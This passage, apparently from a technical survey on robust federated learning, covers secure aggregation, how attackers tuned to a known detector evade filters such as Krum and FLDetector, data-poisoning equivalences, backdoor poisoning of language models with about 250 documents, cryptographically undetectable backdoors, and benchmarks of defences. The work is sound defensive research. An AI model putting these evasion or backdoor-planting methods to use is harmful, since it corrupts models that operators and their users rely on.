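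Each peer compares its value with the number in the question and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. It splits the answer into secret shares and sends them to its committee. The committee multiplies the hidden answer $b$ by $1 - b$ and reveals only the product, which is zero only when $b$ is 0 or 1. A Byzantine peer can therefore change a count by at most one, however extreme its update. Committees pass their hidden counts up the tree, and the top committee adds noise before revealing the total. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of all peers be Byzantine, that identities be verified, and that the network deliver messages on time.

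Giskard's traffic per peer grows slowly with the number of peers, but it is already very high in a network of 1,000. To compute the median of a single number when 10% of peers are Byzantine, the busiest peer sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 peers and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Traffic is proportional to the number of weights, so even a small model with 10,000 weights would require that peer to transfer about 20 petabytes per round in the larger network. Touat and colleagues calculated these figures by counting the messages in their implementation, without running a network of that size.

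In a network of a million peers, Giskard reduces the busiest peer's traffic by a factor of 722 compared with a design in which one committee does all the work, if 1% of peers are Byzantine. If 20% are, committees have to be much larger, and Giskard reduces that traffic by a factor of only 14, from 44.4 to 3.09 petabytes.

The accuracy results come from separate simulations without encryption. With 25 Byzantine peers out of 100, just over the protocol's limit, Giskard's median reached 93% accuracy on handwritten digits under an inner product manipulation attack when the peers' data differed moderately. When most peers had very uneven data, its accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 47% for the trimmed mean. A spectral method called CAF reached 97%, but it would take too much computation to run while keeping the updates private.

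Adding noise late gave Giskard an advantage over CAF in a test with 11,850 peers, 24% of them Byzantine. With the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 100, Giskard reached 63% accuracy under inner product manipulation, while CAF with noise added by each peer reached 16%. But an $\varepsilon$ of 100 gives almost no formal privacy. At $\varepsilon = 10$, which still gives weak privacy, Giskard stayed near 91% accuracy against attackers who reversed their updates, about 56 points ahead of the methods with local noise.

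Stronger privacy or larger models require more peers, because every count reveals a little private information and Giskard needs separate counts for each weight. By Touat and colleagues' formula, training 10,000 weights for 100 rounds, with ten questions per weight in each round, at $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 to every count. That noise hardly matters with a million peers, but with a thousand it would hide the answers.

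## Why an attacker who knows the detector can pass it

A server cannot catch every attacker, even if it reads every update in full. An attacker who knows the detector's rule can run it on its own machine and send only updates that pass. The detector has to accept honest updates, so the more these vary, the more harm such an attacker can do.

### Hiding in the noise

Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest updates vary independently in every entry with a standard deviation of 0.001. A typical honest update then lies $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.001 = 1.0$ from the honest mean. An attacker who can estimate that mean shifts every entry of it by half a standard deviation and sends the result. No single entry looks odd, because 62% of honest values lie further from the mean. The whole vector lies only 0.5 from the mean, half as far as a typical honest update, because it contains none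 of the random noise. It is also about 1.12 from a typical honest update, while two honest updates are about 1.41 apart. A distance test such as Krum's score therefore ranks the false update ahead of the honest ones.

One round of this does little harm. If 20 of 100 participants send the false update, they move the average by 0.1 standard deviations per entry, about as much as the honest participants' noise does (0.09). But the noise points in a new direction each round and mostly cancels, while the attackers always push the same way. After 100 rounds, their pushes add up to 10 standard deviations, compared with about 0.9 for the noise.

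A spectral filter might catch these particular attackers, because their 20 false updates all deviate from the mean in the same direction. When the noise is independent in every entry, honest updates deviate in directions almost perpendicular to one another. In real data, however, honest updates often differ widely along a few shared directions, for example according to the language participants write in. Attackers who push along one of those directions do not stand out.

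### What the server can learn from history

Attackers who hide in batch noise rely on the server to forget who sent what. The limit that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved for rules without memory covers every method whose result stays the same when the participants' names are shuffled in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all of this kind. For some losses with curvature of at least $\mu$, such a method stays above the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to

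$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long it trains. Here $\delta$ is the attackers' share and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

Suppose 100 honest participants each have a 20% chance per round of drawing a batch with a gradient of 1, and otherwise get 0, so the true gradient is 0.2. Now suppose 80 honest participants always send 0 and 20 attackers always send 1, so the true gradient is 0. The server receives about twenty 1s and eighty 0s per round in both cases. It can tell them apart only by using participants' names to track what each one sends across rounds. An attacker sends 1 every time, while an honest participant in the first case would send ten 1s in a row about once in 10 million tries.

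Worker momentum uses this history by having participants send running averages, which settle near 0.2 for everyone in the first case and split into 0s and 1s in the second. In the example with a million weights, momentum also shrinks the noise that attackers can hide in. The table assumes that attackers still shift each entry by half the standard deviation of what honest participants send, and that the running averages have already settled. All figures are in standard deviations of a single gradient.

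| Honest participants send | Standard deviation of what they send | Attackers' total push after 100 rounds | Honest noise after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest gradient | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The push still grows faster than the noise. After 1,000 rounds with $\beta = 0.99$, the push would be about 7, compared with 2.7 for the noise. In their convergence proof, Karimireddy and colleagues therefore average over more rounds in longer runs, shrinking $1-\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds. The variance of honest messages then tends to zero as $T$ grows.

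The proof also requires the attackers to be the same participants in every round. If a different group can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Momentum can also help attackers, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that they can get past centred clipping by using the momentum the server broadcasts.

### Unusual data that is honest

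A participant's history doesn't help when an honest participant consistently differs from the others. Suppose the 20 participants who always send 1 are hospitals that treat a rare disease. Their messages are identical to those of the 20 attackers in every round, so for any detector that uses only the messages, the detection rate for these attackers equals the false-alarm rate for these hospitals. An operator who accepts false alarms for 5% of such hospitals will catch 5% of such attackers.

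When the two groups overlap without being identical, a detector can do somewhat better. Suppose it gives each participant a score, honest scores follow a bell curve, and attackers' scores follow the same curve shifted up by half a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of honest participants then flags about 13% of attackers. Moving the threshold changes both percentages, but no threshold separates the groups completely.

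The mimic attack copies an honest participant's update, so the malicious updates overlap completely with honest ones. Zhang and colleagues call these copies indistinguishable from legitimate updates. The harm comes from the number of copies, which the server can limit only if it controls who can enrol or has reason to expect that honest updates will never be so alike.

### False data, honestly processed

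An attacker may be able to do as much damage with false data as by forging updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems in which each user has a personal model and a penalty ties the personal models to a shared one. If a user can bring the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that converge, they can get as close to that target as they like with false data alone.

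Suppose the shared model has one weight, which settles at the mean of ten users' personal weights. Nine honest users have a personal weight of 1, and the tenth, an attacker, wants the shared weight to be 2. The attacker can forge gradients until the shared weight reaches 2, or supply data that imply a personal weight of 11, since (9 + 11)/10 = 2. If the attacker supplies the data, then once training settles, the attacker's unaltered software sends the same gradient that the attacker would otherwise have forged.

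The general proof has the same two steps. First, a gradient that converges is one that some fixed personal model would produce. Second, honest training on enough examples labelled according to that model arrives at it. The second step works only if users who supply enough consistent data always get the personal model that their data imply. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression have this property. They also assume convex losses and a constant step size.

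Neural networks generally lack the property. For example, swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the network's answers, so the data don't determine a single set of weights. The theory still covers networks in which only the last layer is trained. However, it describes the end of training, not a single round, so it doesn't show that false data could overwrite a model as suddenly as a forged update can. Avent and colleagues' conjecture that forged updates are strictly more powerful than false data may therefore still be true for neural networks.

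Where false data and false updates are equivalent, the known limits on resisting false updates also apply to false data. No algorithm can bound the error once half of the users supply false data. If $F$ of $N$ users supply false data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest difference between honest users' preferred models. For 10 users in 100, that is about 11% of the difference.

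The equivalence also limits what an operator gains by verifying the software. Users with false data can hand over their entire dataset and prove that they did every calculation correctly. In content moderation, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, so users with false data can also claim that the data reflect their real opinions. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding such data as outliers may be unethical because it can mean ignoring a minority's view.

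### Checking the data itself

Some data must obey laws that an attacker can't change. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies water facilities that jointly train a detector of cyberattacks. Honest facilities have different equipment and daily cycles, so their updates vary widely. A compromised facility could hide malicious updates within this variation and train the shared detector to treat the signs of a particular attack as normal.

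Their defence checks whether the sensor readings behind an update are physically possible. Suppose a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres takes in 10 litres of water a second and lets out 4. Its level must rise by 1.5 centimetres in five seconds, so a record in which it falls can't be genuine. Each plant must prove in zero knowledge, without revealing its readings, that they satisfy relations like this one, and the server excludes plants that can't.

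The check works only where the plant has sensors, and some attacks break none of the measured relations. An attacker who knows the relations can also adjust its false readings to satisfy them, although in tests attacks adjusted this way did considerably less damage. More fundamentally, a plant could prove that one set of readings is valid and train on another, because Nijsse and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the update comes from the data the plant committed to. No comparable law governs text typed on a phone, so a keyboard's operator has nothing similar to check.

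### Behaviour on rare inputs

Testing the finished model does not require knowing which participants were honest, but ordinary tests reveal little about its behaviour on rare inputs. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears in one input out of 100,000. A test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of not containing the phrase. Even if the model fails on every input with the phrase, its true accuracy falls by only 0.001 percentage points. If the model is about 90% accurate, chance alone moves its score on such a test by around 0.3 points, 300 times as much. The backdoor is even harder to find this way if the attacker chooses a phrase that nobody would use by accident.

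Such a backdoor may also take very little data to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

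An attacker could poison both the smallest and the largest model with 250 documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

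If 1,000 participants divided the largest model's training text equally, the 250 documents would be 0.16% of one participant's share. However, Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, with no aggregation rule to limit the influence of any one source, so their result does not show how many documents an attacker would need if the server clipped or trimmed updates. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that language models usually receive before release. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

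Still, the finding suggests that the attackers' share of the data alone is a poor measure of the risk of a backdoor. An attacker may need no more documents for a larger training run, even though those documents would make up a smaller share of the data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Besides measuring accuracy, a defender who suspects a backdoor can search for triggers or examine the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors every such search fails, unless the defender can solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

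"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

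The first proof covers a bank that can query the model but not look inside it. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. The method works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check but still could not find an input that passes it.

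The second proof covers a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the tampered numbers from random ones if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers already rely on similar problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof applies to a simple network that has one layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, which relies on a different problem being hard.

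*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends these results to standard image classifiers with many layers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends them with a guarantee that does not depend on the detector's computing power.

In all of these proofs the attacker controls the training or the weights, so in federated learning they apply most directly to a dishonest server. A participant could have the same power if the server takes a plain average, because it could then replace the whole model, but not if the aggregation rule limits its influence. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. The server also chooses the random starting weights, but it is not known whether a backdoor hidden in them would survive further training. Participants who distrust the server can generate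 the random numbers jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one of them is honest.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. To plant a trigger rule this way, the attacker needs the training process to learn the rule from examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggering or not, can run the same process and learn the rule too.

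Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender who has never seen the backdoor operate is unlikely to have the marked examples. The proof also does not cover a participant that writes its own updates instead of training on false labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*: it removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

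They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the method picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 attempts with fresh random numbers is right about 99% of the time. This works even if the program fails on $x + y$ itself, because each attempt runs the program on other, random inputs.

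A model with a backdoor resembles the faulty program, since it is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that an attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea by running the model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combining the outputs, without ever examining the weights.

To combine the answers, the defender has to know something about how the correct answers to different inputs are related. For addition, the rules of arithmetic provide this knowledge. For models, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a type of yes-or-no function that includes shallow decision trees. They also prove that no method can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody has shown that the correct next word in a sentence follows a rule this simple. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary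 evidence that the approach could work for real models.

A defender can also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, a defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied in 2022. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and the defender can't keep increasing the noise without spoiling the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

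Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when defence becomes impossible. They require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending a model is exactly as hard as learning the correct function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for kinds rich enough to support obfuscation (rewriting a program so that nobody can work out what it does).

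### What robust aggregation still guarantees

Robust aggregation limits every participant's influence without having to identify the attackers, so its limits still apply to an attacker who passes every detector. Suppose the server in the million-weight example clips every update to within 1.0 of a reference near the honest mean. Each of the 100 participants can then move the average by at most 0.01, so 20 attackers together can move it by at most 0.2, whatever they send and however much they know. The attackers who hid in the noise moved it by 0.1, so they gave up only half of the influence that clipping allows.

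If attackers push the model by a bounded amount each round, honest gradients can stop the drift because they grow as the model moves from its best value. Suppose the honest loss for one weight is $\tfrac{c}{2}w^2$ and attackers shift the average gradient by 0.1 in every round. The weight settles at a distance of $0.1/c$ from its best value, where the two effects cancel. That distance is 0.1 when the curvature $c$ is 1 and 10 when it is 0.01. When $c$ is zero, as it is for a weight that matters only on inputs no honest participant has, the pushes keep adding up. A limit on influence per round therefore slows a backdoor on rare inputs but doesn't prevent it.

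## Testing a defence before relying on it

A guarantee holds only under its assumptions, such as a limit on the number of attackers, and an operator can rarely be sure that a real system meets them. The operator can instead attack a copy of the system and measure the damage. Most papers that propose a defence report such a test, but two large evaluations from 2025 found that the results depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

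### Fifteen attacks

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained one network to read handwritten digits and a larger one to classify small photographs. For each network they used two algorithms (FedSGD and a version of FedAvg that weights all clients equally) and two ways of dividing the data (evenly mixed and uneven), which makes 2,040 settings in all.

Eight of the attacks aim at general damage. The table gives the model's accuracy under each one, averaged over the defences, algorithms and data splits.

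| Attack | What the attackers send | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian | Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | Their own updates, reversed | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | The honest mean, shifted slightly in every entry | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | A negative multiple of the honest mean | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang | A step against the honest direction, sized so that Krum selects it | 60.9% | 50.5% |
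| MinMax | The honest mean, shifted as far as the largest gap between honest updates allows | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| MinSum | The same, with a limit on the sum of squared distances | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest update | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Random noise, the crudest attack, did the most damage on the photographs. A Little Is Enough did almost no damage there because its standard formula made the shift too small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to tune the attack by hand, so a defence that survives an attack at its default settings may still fail against someone who adjusts them.

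Uneven data helped the subtler attacks most. When clients used FedSGD on the digits, accuracy under the MinMax attack was 87% with evenly mixed data and 28% with uneven data.

The other seven attacks try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. This table shows how often they succeeded.

| Attack | Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Swap one label for another | 26.6% | 9.1% |
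| BadNets | Add a mark to training images and relabel them | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Distributed backdoor | Give each attacker one piece of the mark | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| Alternating minimisation | Train in turn for the backdoor and for a normal-looking update | 43.0% | 5.1% |
| Model replacement | Enlarge a backdoored update until it overwrites the average | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge case | Put false labels on rare inputs | 59.7% | 40.5% |
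| Neurotoxin | Change only weights that honest clients seldom update | 52.2% | 25.5% |

BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the backdoor attacks, was the most successful. The more elaborate attacks have more settings to tune, and the best values differ from one dataset to another.

### Which defences held

The next table ranks the defences by their accuracy on the digits under the eight general attacks. The last two columns give the success rate of the seven targeted attacks, where lower is better. Two of the defences were not described earlier. Auror groups clients by the entries of their updates that differ most, and CRFL clips the model and adds noise to it.

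| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Targeted success, digits | Targeted success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
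| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | Crashed | 47.9% | Crashed |
| CRFL | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% | Crashed |
| *Plain mean* | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
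| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

Six defences did worse on the digits than no defence. This is probably partly because several of these attacks keep false updates close to honest ones to pass a filter, which also limits how far they can shift a plain mean.

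FLAME came closest to doing well on every measure. FLTrust preserved accuracy best and was the only defence to average about 80% when the data was uneven. But its server had data from the same source as the clients' data, an advantage many operators won't have. Krum and its relatives stopped most backdoors but did little against general damage, while norm clipping did the reverse. An operator who tested for only one of these threats could easily choose a defence that fails against the other.

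Bucketing's poor result may be due to unsuitable settings rather than the method itself. The targeted attacks hardly affect overall accuracy, yet under them bucketing averaged 48% on the digits, compared with 90% for the plain mean. A run without attackers would have helped to show whether the settings were the cause.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the number of attackers among 50 clients from 5 to 24 on the digits. Accuracy under general attacks fell by about 35 points with Krum, 20 with FLAME and only 1 with FLTrust or DnC. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, which 24 attackers among 50 clients just violate, so the drop doesn't contradict the guarantee. Under backdoor attacks, the attackers' success stayed lowest with FLAME and rose most with FLTrust and DnC.

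Computation time varied even more than accuracy. Most of the simple robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, while DnC took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times.

### Six weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring problems in the way their authors had tested them.

| Problem | How common | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
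| Easy dataset | About 30% use only handwritten digits | The task survives attacks without much help |
| Identical client data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so false ones stand out |
| Slow algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD | Attackers get more rounds, which exaggerates the damage |
| Small setting | Only 24% test a large fleet of devices | The test ignores the cost of controlling many clients |
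| Naive attacks | About 40% | The defence never meets a capable opponent |
| Overall accuracy only | All but 4% | Harm to particular clients stays hidden |

The first figure looks too high. In the paper's own list, 35 of the 50 papers use the digits, but only six use them alone.

To measure how much these choices matter, Khan and colleagues tested three defences again, usually with 20% of clients malicious.

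A version of the Fang attack tailored to the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by only a point or two on the digits under FedAvg, but by up to 50% on the photographs. The way the data was divided among clients also mattered. The pictures of clothing were divided using a Dirichlet split, which gives clients different amounts of data and different mixes of labels. Making this split more uneven lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% with one. A stronger attack, which recalculates its direction and size every round, lowered it to 51%. With another common split, which puts clients into groups with nearly identical data inside each group, accuracy under the first attack never fell below 75%.

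The training algorithm made a similar difference. In an earlier study, the Fang attack had lowered accuracy on the digits from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, training took 50 rounds and the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. This is reassuring for a model that trains once and stops, but if a model keeps learning from its users, attackers have far more than 50 rounds, whichever algorithm it uses.

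FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one and removes clients whose updates deviate too far from the prediction. It made no mistakes on images of digits or clothing, even when the images or labels were slightly noisy. But it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

Khan and colleagues then designed an attack for it. The attacker calculates the server's prediction and adds a small harmful vector $p$:

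$$g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + p.$$

The length of $p$ is the average gap between clients' predicted and actual updates, so the attacker's prediction error looks normal. The server bases each prediction on the attacker's previous false update, so the deviations can add up. In the earlier example, the honest client's prediction error was 0.15. An attacker who starts at an honest −8 and adds 0.15 per round would send +8 after 107 rounds if the model barely moved.

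This table shows the results with 20% attackers.

| Images | Honest removed, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest removed, FedAvg | Attackers missed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Clothing | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| Photographs | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST characters | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tests also covered attacker shares of 5%, 10% and 15%. Across all 32 combinations, FLDetector caught every attacker in two and none in 20. In one FedSGD test with 20 attackers among 100 clients, it removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the attackers. This left the system more exposed than before, because the attackers' share of the remaining clients rose from 20% to 31%.

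FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating what honest clients would have sent. It restored accuracy on the digits from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. Accuracy remained 8 to 11 points below the original on the FEMNIST characters and 19 points below on the photographs. When Khan and colleagues gave it a list of attackers that missed 30% of them and wrongly included 30% of the honest clients, accuracy on the characters reached 67%, barely above the damaged model's 66%.

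Retraining from scratch without the attackers sometimes worked better than FedRecover. In one comparison with the same number of real client updates, retraining reached about 80% and FedRecover reached about 76%. FedRecover also had to store about 200 GB of old updates for the digit test.

### A plain average that survived

One of Khan and colleagues' results suggests that little defence is needed when few clients are malicious. They trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 chosen in each of 1,500 rounds. The server took a plain mean of the clients' updates and passed it to the Adam optimiser. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect below 2%, though elsewhere they put this limit at 5%.

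If 1% of clients are malicious, about 600 of the 1,500 rounds include at least one, so the attackers had opportunities to attack. But the test covered only one type of attack, and a plain mean has no protection against a single extremely large update. The result therefore supports a light defence for large fleets, such as norm clipping, more than no defence.

### Overall accuracy can hide the damage

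The attack on the trimmed mean lowered overall accuracy on the FEMNIST characters from 82% to 66% and left most individual clients with accuracy below 66%.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading when some labels have far more examples than others. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the photographs for every label except one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, apparently better than the 43% they had measured with equal numbers of photographs per label. But the model was right 64% of the time on the common label and only about 23% of the time on the other nine.

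### An acceptance test

An operator should write down the pass criteria before running anything, so that they can't be adjusted to fit the results. The test then needs four runs, with plain averaging and the defence each run with and without an attack. Running the defence without an attack shows how much it harms honest clients. Running the attack against plain averaging shows whether it is strong enough to test the defence. On Stack Overflow with 1% attackers, the attack did so little damage to plain averaging that any defence that did no harm itself would have passed.

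The test data should keep its real divisions, by hospital, device or writer. If a dataset has to be divided artificially, the split should be a Dirichlet split at several levels of unevenness, including one higher than the operator expects.

The simulated attacker should know the aggregation rule, its settings and any threshold. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this. It tries A Little Is Enough or inner product manipulation at a range of sizes against the actual rule, and uses the size that moves the result furthest from the honest mean. The largest shift isn't necessarily the most harmful, and in the paper's example the trimmed mean performed well against the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but poorly against two other attacks. A detector should be tested against an attack written specially for it, as FLDetector was. Yue and colleagues found that no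 existing defence was robust in every case when the server didn't know the attack in advance, so some runs should combine several attacks or switch between them during training.

Each attack should be run at the expected share of attackers, at the maximum share the defence is set to tolerate, and slightly above that maximum. The last run shows whether the defence weakens gradually or fails suddenly.

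Test runs should last as long as real training, since some attacks, such as the backdoor on European-style 7s, take time to work. The operator should also repeat each run with different random seeds.

González and colleagues score a defence by its highest accuracy during training under each attack, then take the lowest of these scores. Judging by the worst attack makes sense because a real attacker would choose it, but using the highest accuracy is too generous. In an example from EPFL and INRIA's *ByzFL Documentation*, with three honest clients and one attacker, accuracy was 93% after 300 steps, 86% after 400 and 95% after 500. An operator who stopped at 400 would have released a model with 86% accuracy, so the score should come from the model the operator would release.

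An operator testing a detector should record how many honest clients it excludes and which ones. If it excludes none of 300 honest clients, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest clients, again with none excluded. Extra rounds with the same clients don't help much, since false alarms tend to recur on the same clients.

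These marks are only an example, and a medical system would probably need stricter ones.

| Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Defence without an attack | Within 1 point of plain averaging overall, and within 3 for every client and label |
| Worst general attack at the planned limit | Within 5 points of the model trained without an attack |
| Worst targeted attack | Succeeds at most 5 points more often than the clean model makes the same mistake |
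| Honest clients expelled | Under 1% overall and under 3% in any group of users |
| Computation | Finishes within the time allowed for a round |

### Software for running the tests

Zhang and colleagues published their benchmark as FLPoison, which contains all the attacks and defences in the tables above. Each one is a separate module, so an engineer can add a new defence and run the existing attacks against it.

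ByzFL is a Python library that runs a set of experiments from one configuration file. Version 0.0.11 is open source under the MIT licence. The library's future is uncertain, because its catalogue page, *ByzFL*, from the Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at the Swiss university EPFL, lists the centre's support as inactive and the laboratory's as unknown.

Blades is an older suite with a similar purpose, and it includes an adaptive attack. González and colleagues, who have a competing library, consider Blades hard to extend. According to *Blades*, an April 2025 entry in the Ecosyste.ms software index, the suite's developers had last changed its code that February.

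Research software can contain mistakes, so an engineer should first check each aggregation rule on an example small enough to calculate by hand. For the seven gradients used earlier, the trimmed mean with $f = 2$ should return 0.967.

### Extra tests for gossip

FLPoison and ByzFL both simulate a server. However, ByzFL's aggregation rules also work on their own, so an engineer can write a simple gossip simulation in which each peer applies one of these rules to its neighbours' models.

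A test should first vary the attackers' positions in the network. Two attackers among 20 peers can be placed in 190 ways. The engineer can try every placement with peers that average single numbers instead of models, which takes almost no computation, and then train full models on the worst few. In larger networks, the attackers should sit beside the weakest links. They should also send different updates to different neighbours, to push apart the models in the two halves of the network with the weakest connection between them.

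A test of a defence should record how far the honest peers are from one another, how far their mean is from the correct value, and how accurate the worst honest peer's model is. An average over all peers is not enough to judge the result. Suppose the correct value is 2. If half the honest peers end at 0 and half at 4, their mean is correct but every one of them is wrong. If they all end at 3, they agree on the wrong value.

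The run without attackers matters even more in gossip learning than with a server, because strict filtering can split the network. This run should check that two groups joined by a single link still come to agree when they start with different values. Further runs should have attackers stop replying, and flood honest peers with false addresses from the first round.

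## Language-model training open to strangers

A few language-model projects let anyone with enough computing power join without giving a name. Most of these projects pay for accepted work in cryptocurrency.

### Why these runs are hard to defend

The largest run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights published in March 2026. The run averaged updates from at most 20 peers per round, and each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each accepted peer's update therefore made up at least a twentieth of the average, as a hospital's would in a group of 20. Unlike the hospital, the peers had signed no contract, and an expelled peer could enrol again under a new identity.

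Payment gives participants a motive to cheat that is rare in training across phones or hospitals. A peer with no wish to harm the model may still want the money without doing the required training. It could copy another peer's update, register the same machine several times, or train on less text than it should.

Checking for such cheating takes more computing when peers train longer between exchanges. Covenant-72B's peers took 30 local steps over 20 minutes before each exchange. A validator (a machine that scores the peers) would need eight chips for 20 minutes to repeat one of these updates, the same computing the peer used. Peers in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with vetted participants, took 100 steps in about 38 minutes between exchanges.

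Open runs have two advantages over training across hospitals. The operator hands out public text from a common source, so honest updates differ less. The updates also don't need to stay private, so the validator can read each one in full.

### Compressed updates

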